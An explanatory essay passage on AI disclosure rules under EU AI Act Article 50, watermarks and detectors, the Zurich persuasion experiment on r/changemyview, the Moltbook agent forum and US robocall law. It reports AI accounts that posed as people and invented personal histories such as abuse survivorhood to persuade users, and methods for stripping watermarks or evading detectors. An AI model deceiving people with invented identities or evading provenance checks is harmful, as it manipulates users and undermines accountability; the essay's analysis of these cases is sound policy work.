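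Most providers have little reason to argue that nobody needs the notice, since adding one line is much easier than proving that. Companies that sell by phone may have more reason to, because in Luo's 2019 experiment with sales calls, disclosing early that the caller was an AI cut purchases by about four-fifths.

### Help desks where people and AI answer together

The duty covers only direct interaction with an AI, and the guidelines apply this condition to cases where a person and an AI both contribute to a conversation. If an AI tool suggests what an employee should write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, describes the test as whether the AI communicates with the person itself or through a human intermediary.

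According to the European Commission, the mere possibility of human intervention or review does not remove the duty, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee watch over its chatbot. A service that mixes AI and human replies must tell the customer which ones came from the AI. It need not do so for replies that humans, acting as the customer's main conversation partners, have "properly reviewed and sent."

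| How the reply reaches the customer | Does the customer need a notice? |
|---|---|
| An employee writes it with help from an AI tool | No |
| An AI drafts it, and an employee properly reviews and sends it | No |
| An AI sends it, and an employee could step in | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| An AI drafts it, and an employee approves 300 an hour | Probably |

An employee who approves 300 replies an hour has 12 seconds for each one. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research estimated that the average adult reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 48 words in 12 seconds. If the customer's question has 60 words and the draft has 80, reading both once takes about 35 seconds. The help desk would need three employees just to read the questions and drafts, without looking up orders or correcting mistakes.

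The guidelines don't define "properly reviewed" for conversations. For published articles, which have a separate exemption in Article 50(4), they say "cursory editorial approval" doesn't count as human review, and an authority could apply the same reasoning to conversations. It could also argue that someone who only presses "approve" is not the customer's main conversation partner. The company's best defence is that many replies are short. An employee can check "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" against a delivery record in a few seconds, so 300 replies an hour might be reasonable for parcel enquiries but far too fast for complaints about a refused refund.

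An authority would therefore need more than the average speed to decide the case. It would want to compare how long the employee took to approve each draft after it appeared with the draft's length. It would also need to know whether the employee could see the customer's question, whether the software sent drafts automatically after a delay, and how many approvals an hour the company required. The customer can't see any of this information, but most of it should be in the software's logs and the company's instructions to its staff.

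Rejected drafts are useful evidence too, but less so as the AI improves. An employee who approves 300 replies an hour for eight hours handles 2,400. If 4% of the drafts contain an error, that is 96 errors, and an employee who changed nothing all day was not reviewing. If only 0.1% contain an error, the expected number is 2.4, and about one shift in eleven would contain no errors, so a careful reviewer and a careless one could leave the same record. The authority could have the company add deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and count how many the employee catches.

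Another problem is that the duty falls on the provider, the software firm that sells the drafting tool, while the shop that uses the tool sets the quota. The firm may have designed the tool for careful review and not know that a shop demands 300 approvals an hour. The simplest solution is for the tool to label its replies by default, though shops that want customers to believe they are talking to staff will prefer a tool without the label.

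The same boundary gives a fairly clear answer for two of the three emails from the landlady's assistant. The assistant sent the third by itself, so its provider should have designed it to tell the tenant that it was an AI. The landlady rewrote half of the second and sent it herself, so it needs no notice. The first is doubtful because she sent the AI's draft unchanged, and whether it counts as her message depends on whether she read it properly. Settling that may require finding out how carefully she read the draft, but it doesn't require deciding how many of the words must be hers.

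### Agents that name the person they act for

The guidelines apply the duty to AI agents that manage someone's correspondence, make bookings or negotiate contracts. According to the European Commission, agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". For example, a restaurant employee who takes a booking by phone should learn that the caller is an AI and whom it is booking for.

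Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a person, so the Commission expects them to design the agent to identify itself wherever such an interaction is reasonably likely. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines that are not intended to reach a person, so it may not apply to an agent that fills in an online shop's order form, like the one in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

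The second half of the rule has a weak basis in the law. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and doesn't mention the person behind it. The Commission justifies the addition by the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. The aim is sensible, because the restaurant needs to know whom to call if nobody turns up, but a court might not accept the addition as an interpretation of the article.

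It also takes a different approach from World's AgentKit, which confirms that there is a human behind an agent without naming them. The guidelines suggest that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could carry proof of who an agent is and what it is authorised to do. They don't address whether a pseudonym is enough. Someone whose agent asks a clinic about an embarrassing test might reasonably want to stay anonymous until they book an appointment.

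### Text that an editor answers for

Article 50(4) requires deployers, who know how they used the AI, to label *deepfakes*. These are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text rule covers a newspaper's AI summary of a town council's decision, but not an AI-written fantasy novel.

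The text needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The European Commission interprets review strictly, so a person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough. If the newspaper runs the approved article through an AI again and the AI changes its substance, the exemption no longer applies. The name or role of whoever is responsible, with contact details, should also be easy for the public to find.

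This exemption replaces a status rule with a requirement that someone take responsibility for the text. Readers may never learn that an AI wrote the summary, but they know whom to hold accountable if it misstates the vote, just as they would if a reporter had written it. The authority, however, has to judge the quality of the review, as it does at the help desk. Newsrooms at least tend to keep drafts and corrections, and anyone can check a published article against the council's minutes.

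Deepfakes have no such exemption. An editor who approves an AI-generated video of a minister still has to label it, although evidently artistic or satirical works need only a lighter form of labelling. The duty doesn't cover videos faked without AI. It also doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the Commission includes individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in this group.

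The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a functional rule. The measures it lists for very large platforms include prominently marking images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and the Commission notes that this covers fakes made with any technology. A platform doing this has to work out, for example, whether a minister really gave the speech shown in a video, but not which software produced the video. That can be harder than reading an AI label, but it is closer to what viewers need to know.

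### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) instead requires providers to mark the content itself. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that software can read, and providers must make a means of detection available. Someone who receives an image or text can then check where it came from without looking for odd hands or flat prose. The provider knows the origin when the system produces the content, and the mark is meant to pass that information on to anyone who sees it later.

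The simplest mark is *metadata*, information stored in a file alongside its content. It disappears when someone takes a screenshot or copies text into another program. A *watermark* is part of the content itself. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves each time the model chooses a word, and the model favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. A person who doesn't know the key will use them about 50% of the time, and the model will use them more often.

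Suppose the model uses favoured words 70% of the time. A marked text of 200 words then contains about 140 of them, and fewer than one in 100 million equally long human texts would contain so many. If someone replaces half of the words, the count falls to about 120, which roughly three in every 1,000 human texts would reach. Short marked texts are even harder to detect reliably. A marked help-desk reply of 40 words contains about 28 favoured words. A detector that flagged every reply with at least that many would catch a little over half of the marked ones and wrongly flag about 8,000 of every million written by people.

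Experiments also suggest that watermarks work best when nobody is trying to remove them. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), had people heavily paraphrase watermarked text. The detector could still find the mark, but it needed an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, when set to wrongly flag one human-written text in 100,000. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), added noise to watermarked images and had an AI model repaint them. This removed between 93% and 99% of the marks from a scheme that had resisted ordinary editing. Both papers tested earlier watermarks, so they don't show how well those introduced for the AI Act survive.

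The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The European Commission expects them to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, but does not require providers to use technology that isn't yet available. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has judged adequate, gives providers a simpler way to show that they comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires several layers of marking, so that a watermark may survive if the metadata is lost.

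Companies have begun to adapt. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

A detected mark is good evidence that an AI was involved, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that none was, because the marking duty has exceptions. It doesn't cover source code, very short outputs or messages exchanged only between machines. It also exempts translation and standard editing such as grammar correction, though not summaries or substantial rewriting. When a person and an AI both contribute to a text, this line is easier to apply than one based on authorship, because the provider can classify what its tool did to the text. The exemption also covers assistive technology that transforms a disabled person's own words. The man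 in Adler and colleagues' example, who speaks on the phone through an AI copy of his voice, could therefore make calls without a mark that might get them blocked.

Marks are also little help to people who don't check for them. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Commission recognises this problem for deepfakes, where a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark and must add a label that people can see or hear. For most other content, people will benefit only if platforms read the marks and display the result. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 doesn't require this of platforms that only distribute other people's content.

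### Fines and the first four months

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. Authorities can demand information from providers, so they don't have to rely on a chatbot's style to tell whether it is an AI.

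Enforcement arrangements are still incomplete. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The marking duty has applied to most products only since 2 December, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave systems already on the market until then to comply. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) noted that day that providers of these systems now face fines too.

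No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December, but four months is too short a time to judge compliance from that. An authority can act on its own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. But a customer who takes an undisclosed AI for a human has no reason to complain, so complaints are likely to miss the most convincing systems. To find those, authorities will have to inspect companies' systems themselves or hear from someone who works there.

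## Two online forums: one that barred undisclosed AI and one that barred humans

The volunteers who moderate an online forum see only posts, accounts and whatever the hosting company chooses to tell them. Two forums have nevertheless made rules that depend on whether a poster is an AI. r/changemyview, a debating community on Reddit, bars undisclosed AI. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents only.

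### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million members, someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone, and counted the deltas the replies earned.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, reports that software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.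 For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, had a language model choose between them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content. Because a person approved each one, the accounts would probably not have been "bots" under California's 2019 law, even if they had been selling something. The forum's broader rule covered AI-generated content as well as bots.

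| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Members of the forum | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made no clear difference, since the first two rates are almost the same. All three AI rates are well above the members' rate, but they come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team commented on, because the team dropped posts that were later deleted. If people are more likely to delete a post when the replies annoy them, the AI will look more persuasive than it was.

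The full set of comments allows a rough check. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 released comments from 33 accounts, while 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the number above 1,700. The Decoder reports that the accounts received 137 deltas, a rate of 8% or 9% depending on which comment count is used. That is about half the rate in the two best conditions but roughly three times the members' rate.

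The software developer Simon Willison (2025) raised the more serious objection that the experiment may not compare AI with people at all. The prompt he quotes prohibited lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found identity claims of this sort in 43% of the comments and appeals to first-hand experience in 65%. Most members presumably argue from their own lives, so the experiment may have measured the advantage of inventing a convenient life story, which a human liar would also have.

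A delta also shows only that someone who had asked for counterarguments conceded a point. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a test in a less receptive setting. Researchers gave people a chatbot for everyday use and, for some of them, instructed it to argue subtly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The participants knew they were using an AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about AIs that pose as people, but it is a reason not to read the 18% as the share of the public that a hidden bot could persuade.

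### How the breach came to light

According to the researchers' draft, members of the forum never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Reddit itself seems to have removed about 20 of the 33 accounts without knowing that they used AI. When the moderators listed the 13 accounts that were still active, they explained that Reddit had already removed the others for violating its terms of service. The moderators don't name the violations, and Reddit could have identified the accounts from shared devices or network addresses as easily as from the text.

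The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them, as their ethics approval required. In *META*, their public statement of 26 April, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members that they would have refused permission if asked. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on unwitting members.

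The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but its ethics commission said it had no power to stop publication and called the risks minimal. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations the commission made when it reviewed the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that after the public reaction, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action.

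The forum's rule had consequences only because the operators admitted to the moderators that they had broken it. They had to answer to an ethics committee. A company secretly using AI to promote a mattress would not have that reason to tell the moderators.

### What Reddit checks now

In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in a post quoted by Administrata that the site would need to know "whether you are a human". Reddit published the detailed policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", PPC Land reports. Permitted automated accounts now carry an "[App]" label. Accounts that behave suspiciously, for example by posting very fast, must show that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

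The first checks use passkeys, which let someone log in by unlocking their own device with a face, fingerprint or code. In an announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit acknowledges that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something". The company is also considering services such as World ID.

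These checks would probably not have stopped the Zurich team. Its accounts averaged about 46 comments each over four months, or one every two or three days, so their speed would not have raised suspicion. If Reddit had asked for verification anyway, one researcher could have unlocked a phone for all 33 accounts. A credential limited to one per person would have made that harder.

The checks also don't cover who writes the posts. Reddit acknowledges that people will use AI to write and doesn't plan to act on it site-wide, though communities like r/changemyview can have stricter rules. However, Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reported in July that the company was using AI against machine-written marketing. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) noted in November that Reddit still asks only accounts it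 already suspects to prove they are human. The article estimates that, at two cents an upvote, about 40 cents can raise a planted recommendation high enough that chatbots will quote it.

### Detecting AI text

To enforce a ban on AI-written comments, moderators can run comments through a detector. Early detectors mostly measured how predictable each word was, on the theory that language models tend to choose likely words. The better commercial detectors are now classifiers trained on many human and AI texts.

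AI detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and a free one on texts of different kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that other software had disguised. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing a lot of AI text.

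Experienced readers can do well too. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five people who often used ChatGPT for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users were no better at the Turing test, but those users had only a few short chat messages to examine, rather than hundreds of words of polished prose. The Zurich comments, with a median of 226 words, are somewhere in between.

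Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, and a determined operator can train a model to write text that detectors miss, as well as disguising the text afterwards. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had models imitate well-known authors. The best detectors flagged 97% of the passages when the model had only received instructions and examples, but 3% when it had been trained on the author's books. The Zurich team used the same kind of training in their third condition, on the forum's own successful comments. That condition was the least persuasive, so an operator may have to choose between persuading people and avoiding detection.

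People are most at risk of a false accusation when their writing has features that detectors treat as signs of AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by people taking the TOEFL, a test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, though they were rarely wrong about essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common orders, which is the pattern those detectors looked for. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to 12%.

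Those detectors are obsolete, and I would not assume a current one is nearly as biased. But institutions have since acted on weak evidence. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating.

Behaviour can also mislead moderators into taking a person for a bot. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) describes Reddit users who post repetitively by hand, for various reasons. An account that leaves the same joke under hundreds of posts may belong to a person.

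Even a very good detector produces many false accusations on a large forum. Suppose 40,000 people each write ten comments a month, and an operator like the Zurich team adds 400 AI-written ones. A detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text has a likelihood ratio of 190, far better than any CAPTCHA discussed earlier. It flags 380 AI comments and 2,000 human ones, so 84% of its accusations are false. If the errors are random, nearly 2,000 people are falsely accused at least once in the first month.

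Moderators could wait until the detector has flagged three of an account's ten comments. If errors were random, this rule would implicate fewer than one person a month by mistake and still catch an account whose comments the detector usually recognises. But some people's writing is flagged more often than others', and someone whose natural style sets off the detector 30% of the time has a 62% chance of reaching three flags in a month. The stricter rule protects nearly everyone, but it concentrates the remaining false accusations on a few people, who will find it hard to prove that they naturally write that way.

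Even when a detector correctly flags a comment as AI-generated, the flag may not settle whether the comment should be barred. A member might write an argument in Portuguese and have an AI translate it. The detector can't distinguish her comment from the Zurich team's, even though the AI-generated text expresses her own opinion.

### Moltbook and its access keys

Only AI agents were supposed to take part in Moltbook, a forum that looked like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model a persistent identity and a schedule. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days of launch. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and many commentators took them as evidence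 of how machines behave when left to themselves.

Moltbook had no way to check whether its agents were acting on their own. When an agent registered, the forum gave it an access key, a string of characters that works as a password for software. To post, the agent sent the forum's server a message containing the key and the text, and the server published the text if the key was valid. A person who copied the key could write a post and use a one-line command to send it in the same kind of message.

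Every owner could do this with their own agents, and for a while outsiders could do it with anyone's. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million keys. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Fixing the leak could only keep out strangers, because an agent's owner still needs its key to set it up.

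Instead of writing a post themselves, an owner could tell an agent to announce a new religion and let it choose the words. A rule that only AI may post does not obviously forbid this, because an AI did write the post, but such instructions defeat the rule's purpose for anyone who wants to know what agents do unprompted.

### Using the clock to find the human

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used timing to try to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. This is a form of process-based detection, which researchers have also tried on CAPTCHAs. OpenClaw agents run on a "heartbeat", which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. At each heartbeat, an agent checks the forum, decides whether to post, and then goes idle. An owner can prompt an agent at any moment, which interrupts this regular pattern.

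Li measured the rhythm using the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. Posts that come 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart give a value of about 0.2. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a value above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

| Classification | Accounts | Share of those classified | Share of all accounts |
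|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The figures cover two weeks and 55,932 accounts. The method needs at least five posts per account, so it gives no result for four-fifths of them.

There are also reasons to think Li's method misses autonomous agents. An agent may wake every four hours but not post every time. If it posts at random on half of these heartbeats, its coefficient is about 0.7, and the method classifies it as unclear even though no human has intervened. Only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their heartbeats fall below 0.5. Skipping heartbeats at random can't raise the coefficient above 1, but a long interruption can, and Moltbook had one.

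The forum went offline for about 44 hours from 1 February, after the discovery of the open database. (Li also gives 31 January as the starting date, but that doesn't fit the length.) When it returned on 3 February, the old keys no longer worked. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects two groups differently. Accounts with irregular timing should have come back first if attentive humans were behind them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

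This gives the method some support, but less than it seems. Someone had to reconnect every agent by hand, so the first to return were those with attentive owners, who may still let their agents run on their own afterwards. Li also contradicts the main account elsewhere, saying that agents running on a heartbeat needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did. The outage also affects the measure. An agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient well above 1, so unless the calculation leaves out that gap, it would class an otherwise perfectly regular agent as human-influenced.

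Li's estimates of the autonomous share for shorter periods vary accordingly, from 9.2% in the days around the start of the shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the following days. Some of that change may be real, since people were constantly arriving and leaving. But I see the 15.3% as one value in a wide range. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and simple signs in the text, such as promotional language, showed no relation to the timing. A careful owner could also schedule handwritten posts every four hours.

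The finding about the famous posts is more reliable because it depends less on the method. Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that first raised them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, as one would expect if a few people had been pushing them and lost interest. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate analysis which found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as a sign that people were prompting the agents. The pattern could also mean that many agents ran on laptops that their owners closed at night.

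Timing is much better evidence of coordination. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A moderator could act on that pattern without deciding whether a human or an AI wrote the comments.

### Tests that only AI should pass

A forum for agents could instead test visitors before admitting them. Several developers have built reverse CAPTCHAs, which use tasks that are tedious for people but trivial for computers, such as decoding a string or listing prime numbers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, point out that a ten-line script can pass most of these tests, so passing shows that a visitor is automated but not that it is an AI agent.

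Their own design, published in March 2026, tests three abilities at once. The server generates a scenario in ordinary language and spreads it across several web addresses. The visitor has to understand the text, work out which address to request next and remember what earlier pages contained. A simple script can't understand the text, and a language model without tools can't send the requests. A person can do all of this, but not within the time limit, which the designers made much longer than an agent needs and much shorter than a person needs.

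Unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA, this test doesn't become weaker as AI improves. People won't read much faster than they do now, so an unaided human will probably never pass.

But a human with an agent can pass easily. The owner has the agent take the test, then uses the access to post by hand. The design of Xu and colleagues makes this hard to exclude because it defines an agent by what the visitor can do within the time limit, regardless of how the visitor is built. A person and a program working together meet that definition. Testing before every post would only ensure that an agent handles each one, and the agent can copy out its owner's words. This reverses the Idena rental market, since the software passes the test and people use the accounts.

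### Rules on conduct

Most of the disputed posts on both forums came from a person and an AI together. A Zurich researcher approved each comment that a model wrote, and many Moltbook owners prompted the agents that wrote the posts there. Each forum's rule required someone to classify these posts as "human" or "AI", but the evidence needed to do that was on the researchers' and owners' computers.

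r/changemyview could have relied more on a rule against inventing personal experience. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, that would have covered about two-thirds of the Zurich comments, and it would equally cover a person who makes up a trauma to win an argument. Moderators still couldn't check a story about something that happened 20 years ago. They could, however, compare what an account says about itself in different threads, and they wouldn't also have to prove that a machine wrote it.

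A second rule could ban running several accounts without disclosing it. This would have covered all 33 accounts, including those that made honest arguments. Reddit can investigate such cases better than any volunteer because it sees devices and network addresses. Neither rule would keep out an openly labelled bot, but that may not harm debate. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI.

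But the moderators also call the forum "a decidedly human space", and no rule on conduct can ensure that. A single AI account that never lies about its past and argues fairly would comply with both rules and still disappoint a member who came to talk to people. If the forum is meant to offer human company, the moderators need the status rule, and must accept that it mainly binds operators who are honest or have something to lose. Conversely, a labelled bot can still cite dubious authorities. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that disclosure alone doesn't address how an AI builds its credibility.

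The rules Moltbook needed depend on its purpose. If it was meant for agents to exchange useful information, it mostly needed limits on volume. On 5 February the four busiest accounts posted about 118,000 comments, or one every three seconds each. A daily cap of 100 comments per account would have cut that total to 400, whoever was behind them. Since one owner could register hundreds of agents, the cap would have had to apply to owners as well.

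To show what agents do by themselves, Moltbook needed a record of what their owners had told them. It could require every post to include the instruction that led to it, but that record would come from the owner's computer, and an owner who wanted a viral screenshot could edit it. Moltbook could get reliable records by running the agents on its own servers, where it could log each prompt and each heartbeat. It would then be the operator and wouldn't need to guess from a post's timing whether an owner had prompted it, but it would have to pay for every agent's computing.

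## Robocalls and ticket bots: two older American laws with different triggers

Long before chatbots became convincing, the United States had laws on automated callers and automated ticket buyers, with different triggers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", so it depends on what is speaking. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) forbids buyers from getting around a ticket seller's purchase limits, whether or not they use a bot. It regulates conduct, much like the rules that r/changemyview could have relied on.

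### What counts as an artificial voice

Under the TCPA, a caller generally needs consent before using such a voice to deliver a message to a home line (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). A similar ban on calls to mobile phones also applies to calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system". In 2021 the Supreme Court read that phrase so narrowly that it excludes most modern dialling software, so whether the ban applies now often depends on the voice. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

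This rule depends only partly on whether the voice is human. If a call plays a recording of a mayor reading her own speech, the voice is human, but the caller still needs consent because the message is prerecorded. The caller avoids the rule only if a person speaks live.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". It adopted the ruling on 2 February 2024 and released it on 8 February. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the ruling covers both voices that software makes from scratch and voices cloned from a recording of a real person. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, according to Inside Global Tech (2024).

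Less than two weeks before the FCC adopted the ruling, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been the same offence if an impressionist had recorded the message.

Trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's 2024 ruling. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), they used to treat the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding, however far those departed from the statute's plain meaning. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ended this practice by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over faxes. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves and give the FCC's view "appropriate respect", as the majority put it (quoted by Telecompetitor).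 Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that companies that didn't challenge a ruling when it came out could now do so after being sued. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns for free enterprise, thinks the decision fundamentally changes TCPA litigation.

This may change little for a fully automated AI caller. A generated voice is artificial in ordinary English, and a judge can conclude that without relying on the FCC. A company has more room to argue about the words "to deliver a message" in the rule on home lines. It could argue that a chatbot answering questions is holding a conversation, while Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that played the same recording to everyone. The argument is much weaker for mobile phones, because that rule doesn't contain those words. Regulators and courts have already considered a version of this argument in a dispute about calls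 where a person chose each sentence and a machine spoke it.

### Live agents who play recordings

In a *soundboard* call, an agent listens to the customer and answers by pressing keys that play recorded clips. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes keys for phrases such as "I understand" and "yeah", and another key that plays a statement explaining that the agent is a real person using audio clips. The agent may also offer to continue in their own voice.

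The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has a separate rule against telemarketing calls that deliver prerecorded messages. In September 2009, its staff advised that the rule didn't cover soundboard calls. According to JD Supra, the staff reasoned that the agent and the customer were having a conversation, because the agent chose which recording to play in reply. The staff withdrew that advice on 10 November 2016. Customers had complained that the replies didn't fit their questions, even when they asked for a live agent, and the FTC had learned that operators often handled several calls at once.

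The way call centres used the technology had changed more than the technology itself. An agent who handles one call and picks each clip carefully does much the same job as one who reads from a script. An agent who handles four calls at once can give each an average of 15 seconds of attention a minute, so a customer with an unusual question may hear a clip that doesn't answer it.

The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued. According to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC's 2016 staff letter on soundboard technology* (2018), it argued that the FTC should have consulted the public first and that the new position violated free speech. It lost in the trial court in 2017. On 27 April 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case without deciding whether a soundboard call is a robocall, because the letter came from the agency's staff and was not a final decision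 that a court could review.

The same question arose under the TCPA after Yodel Technologies made soundboard calls for NorthStar, a home alarm seller. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that a federal judge in Oklahoma found in July 2019 that these calls required consent. Before the judge's decision, NorthStar had asked the FCC to rule that soundboard calls do not use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message. As a fallback, it asked for a narrower ruling covering only agents who handle one call at a time, according to *FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition*.

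Yodel argued in its own petition that a human operator selects the clips in real time, and that the FCC's original 1992 order on the TCPA concerned messages prerecorded from start to finish, the National Law Review reports. The National Consumer Law Center, writing also for Consumer Reports and other groups, replied that calls made with snippets of a recorded voice should face the same limits as any other prerecorded call.

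On 18 December 2020 the FCC published *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions*, a ruling in which its consumer bureau rejected both requests. Under the ruling, a caller needs consent for any call to a home that begins with a recorded voice, even when a live agent controls the recording. Mintz (2021) points out that this ruling discussed only residential lines. But the 2024 ruling on AI repeated the principle for any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice.

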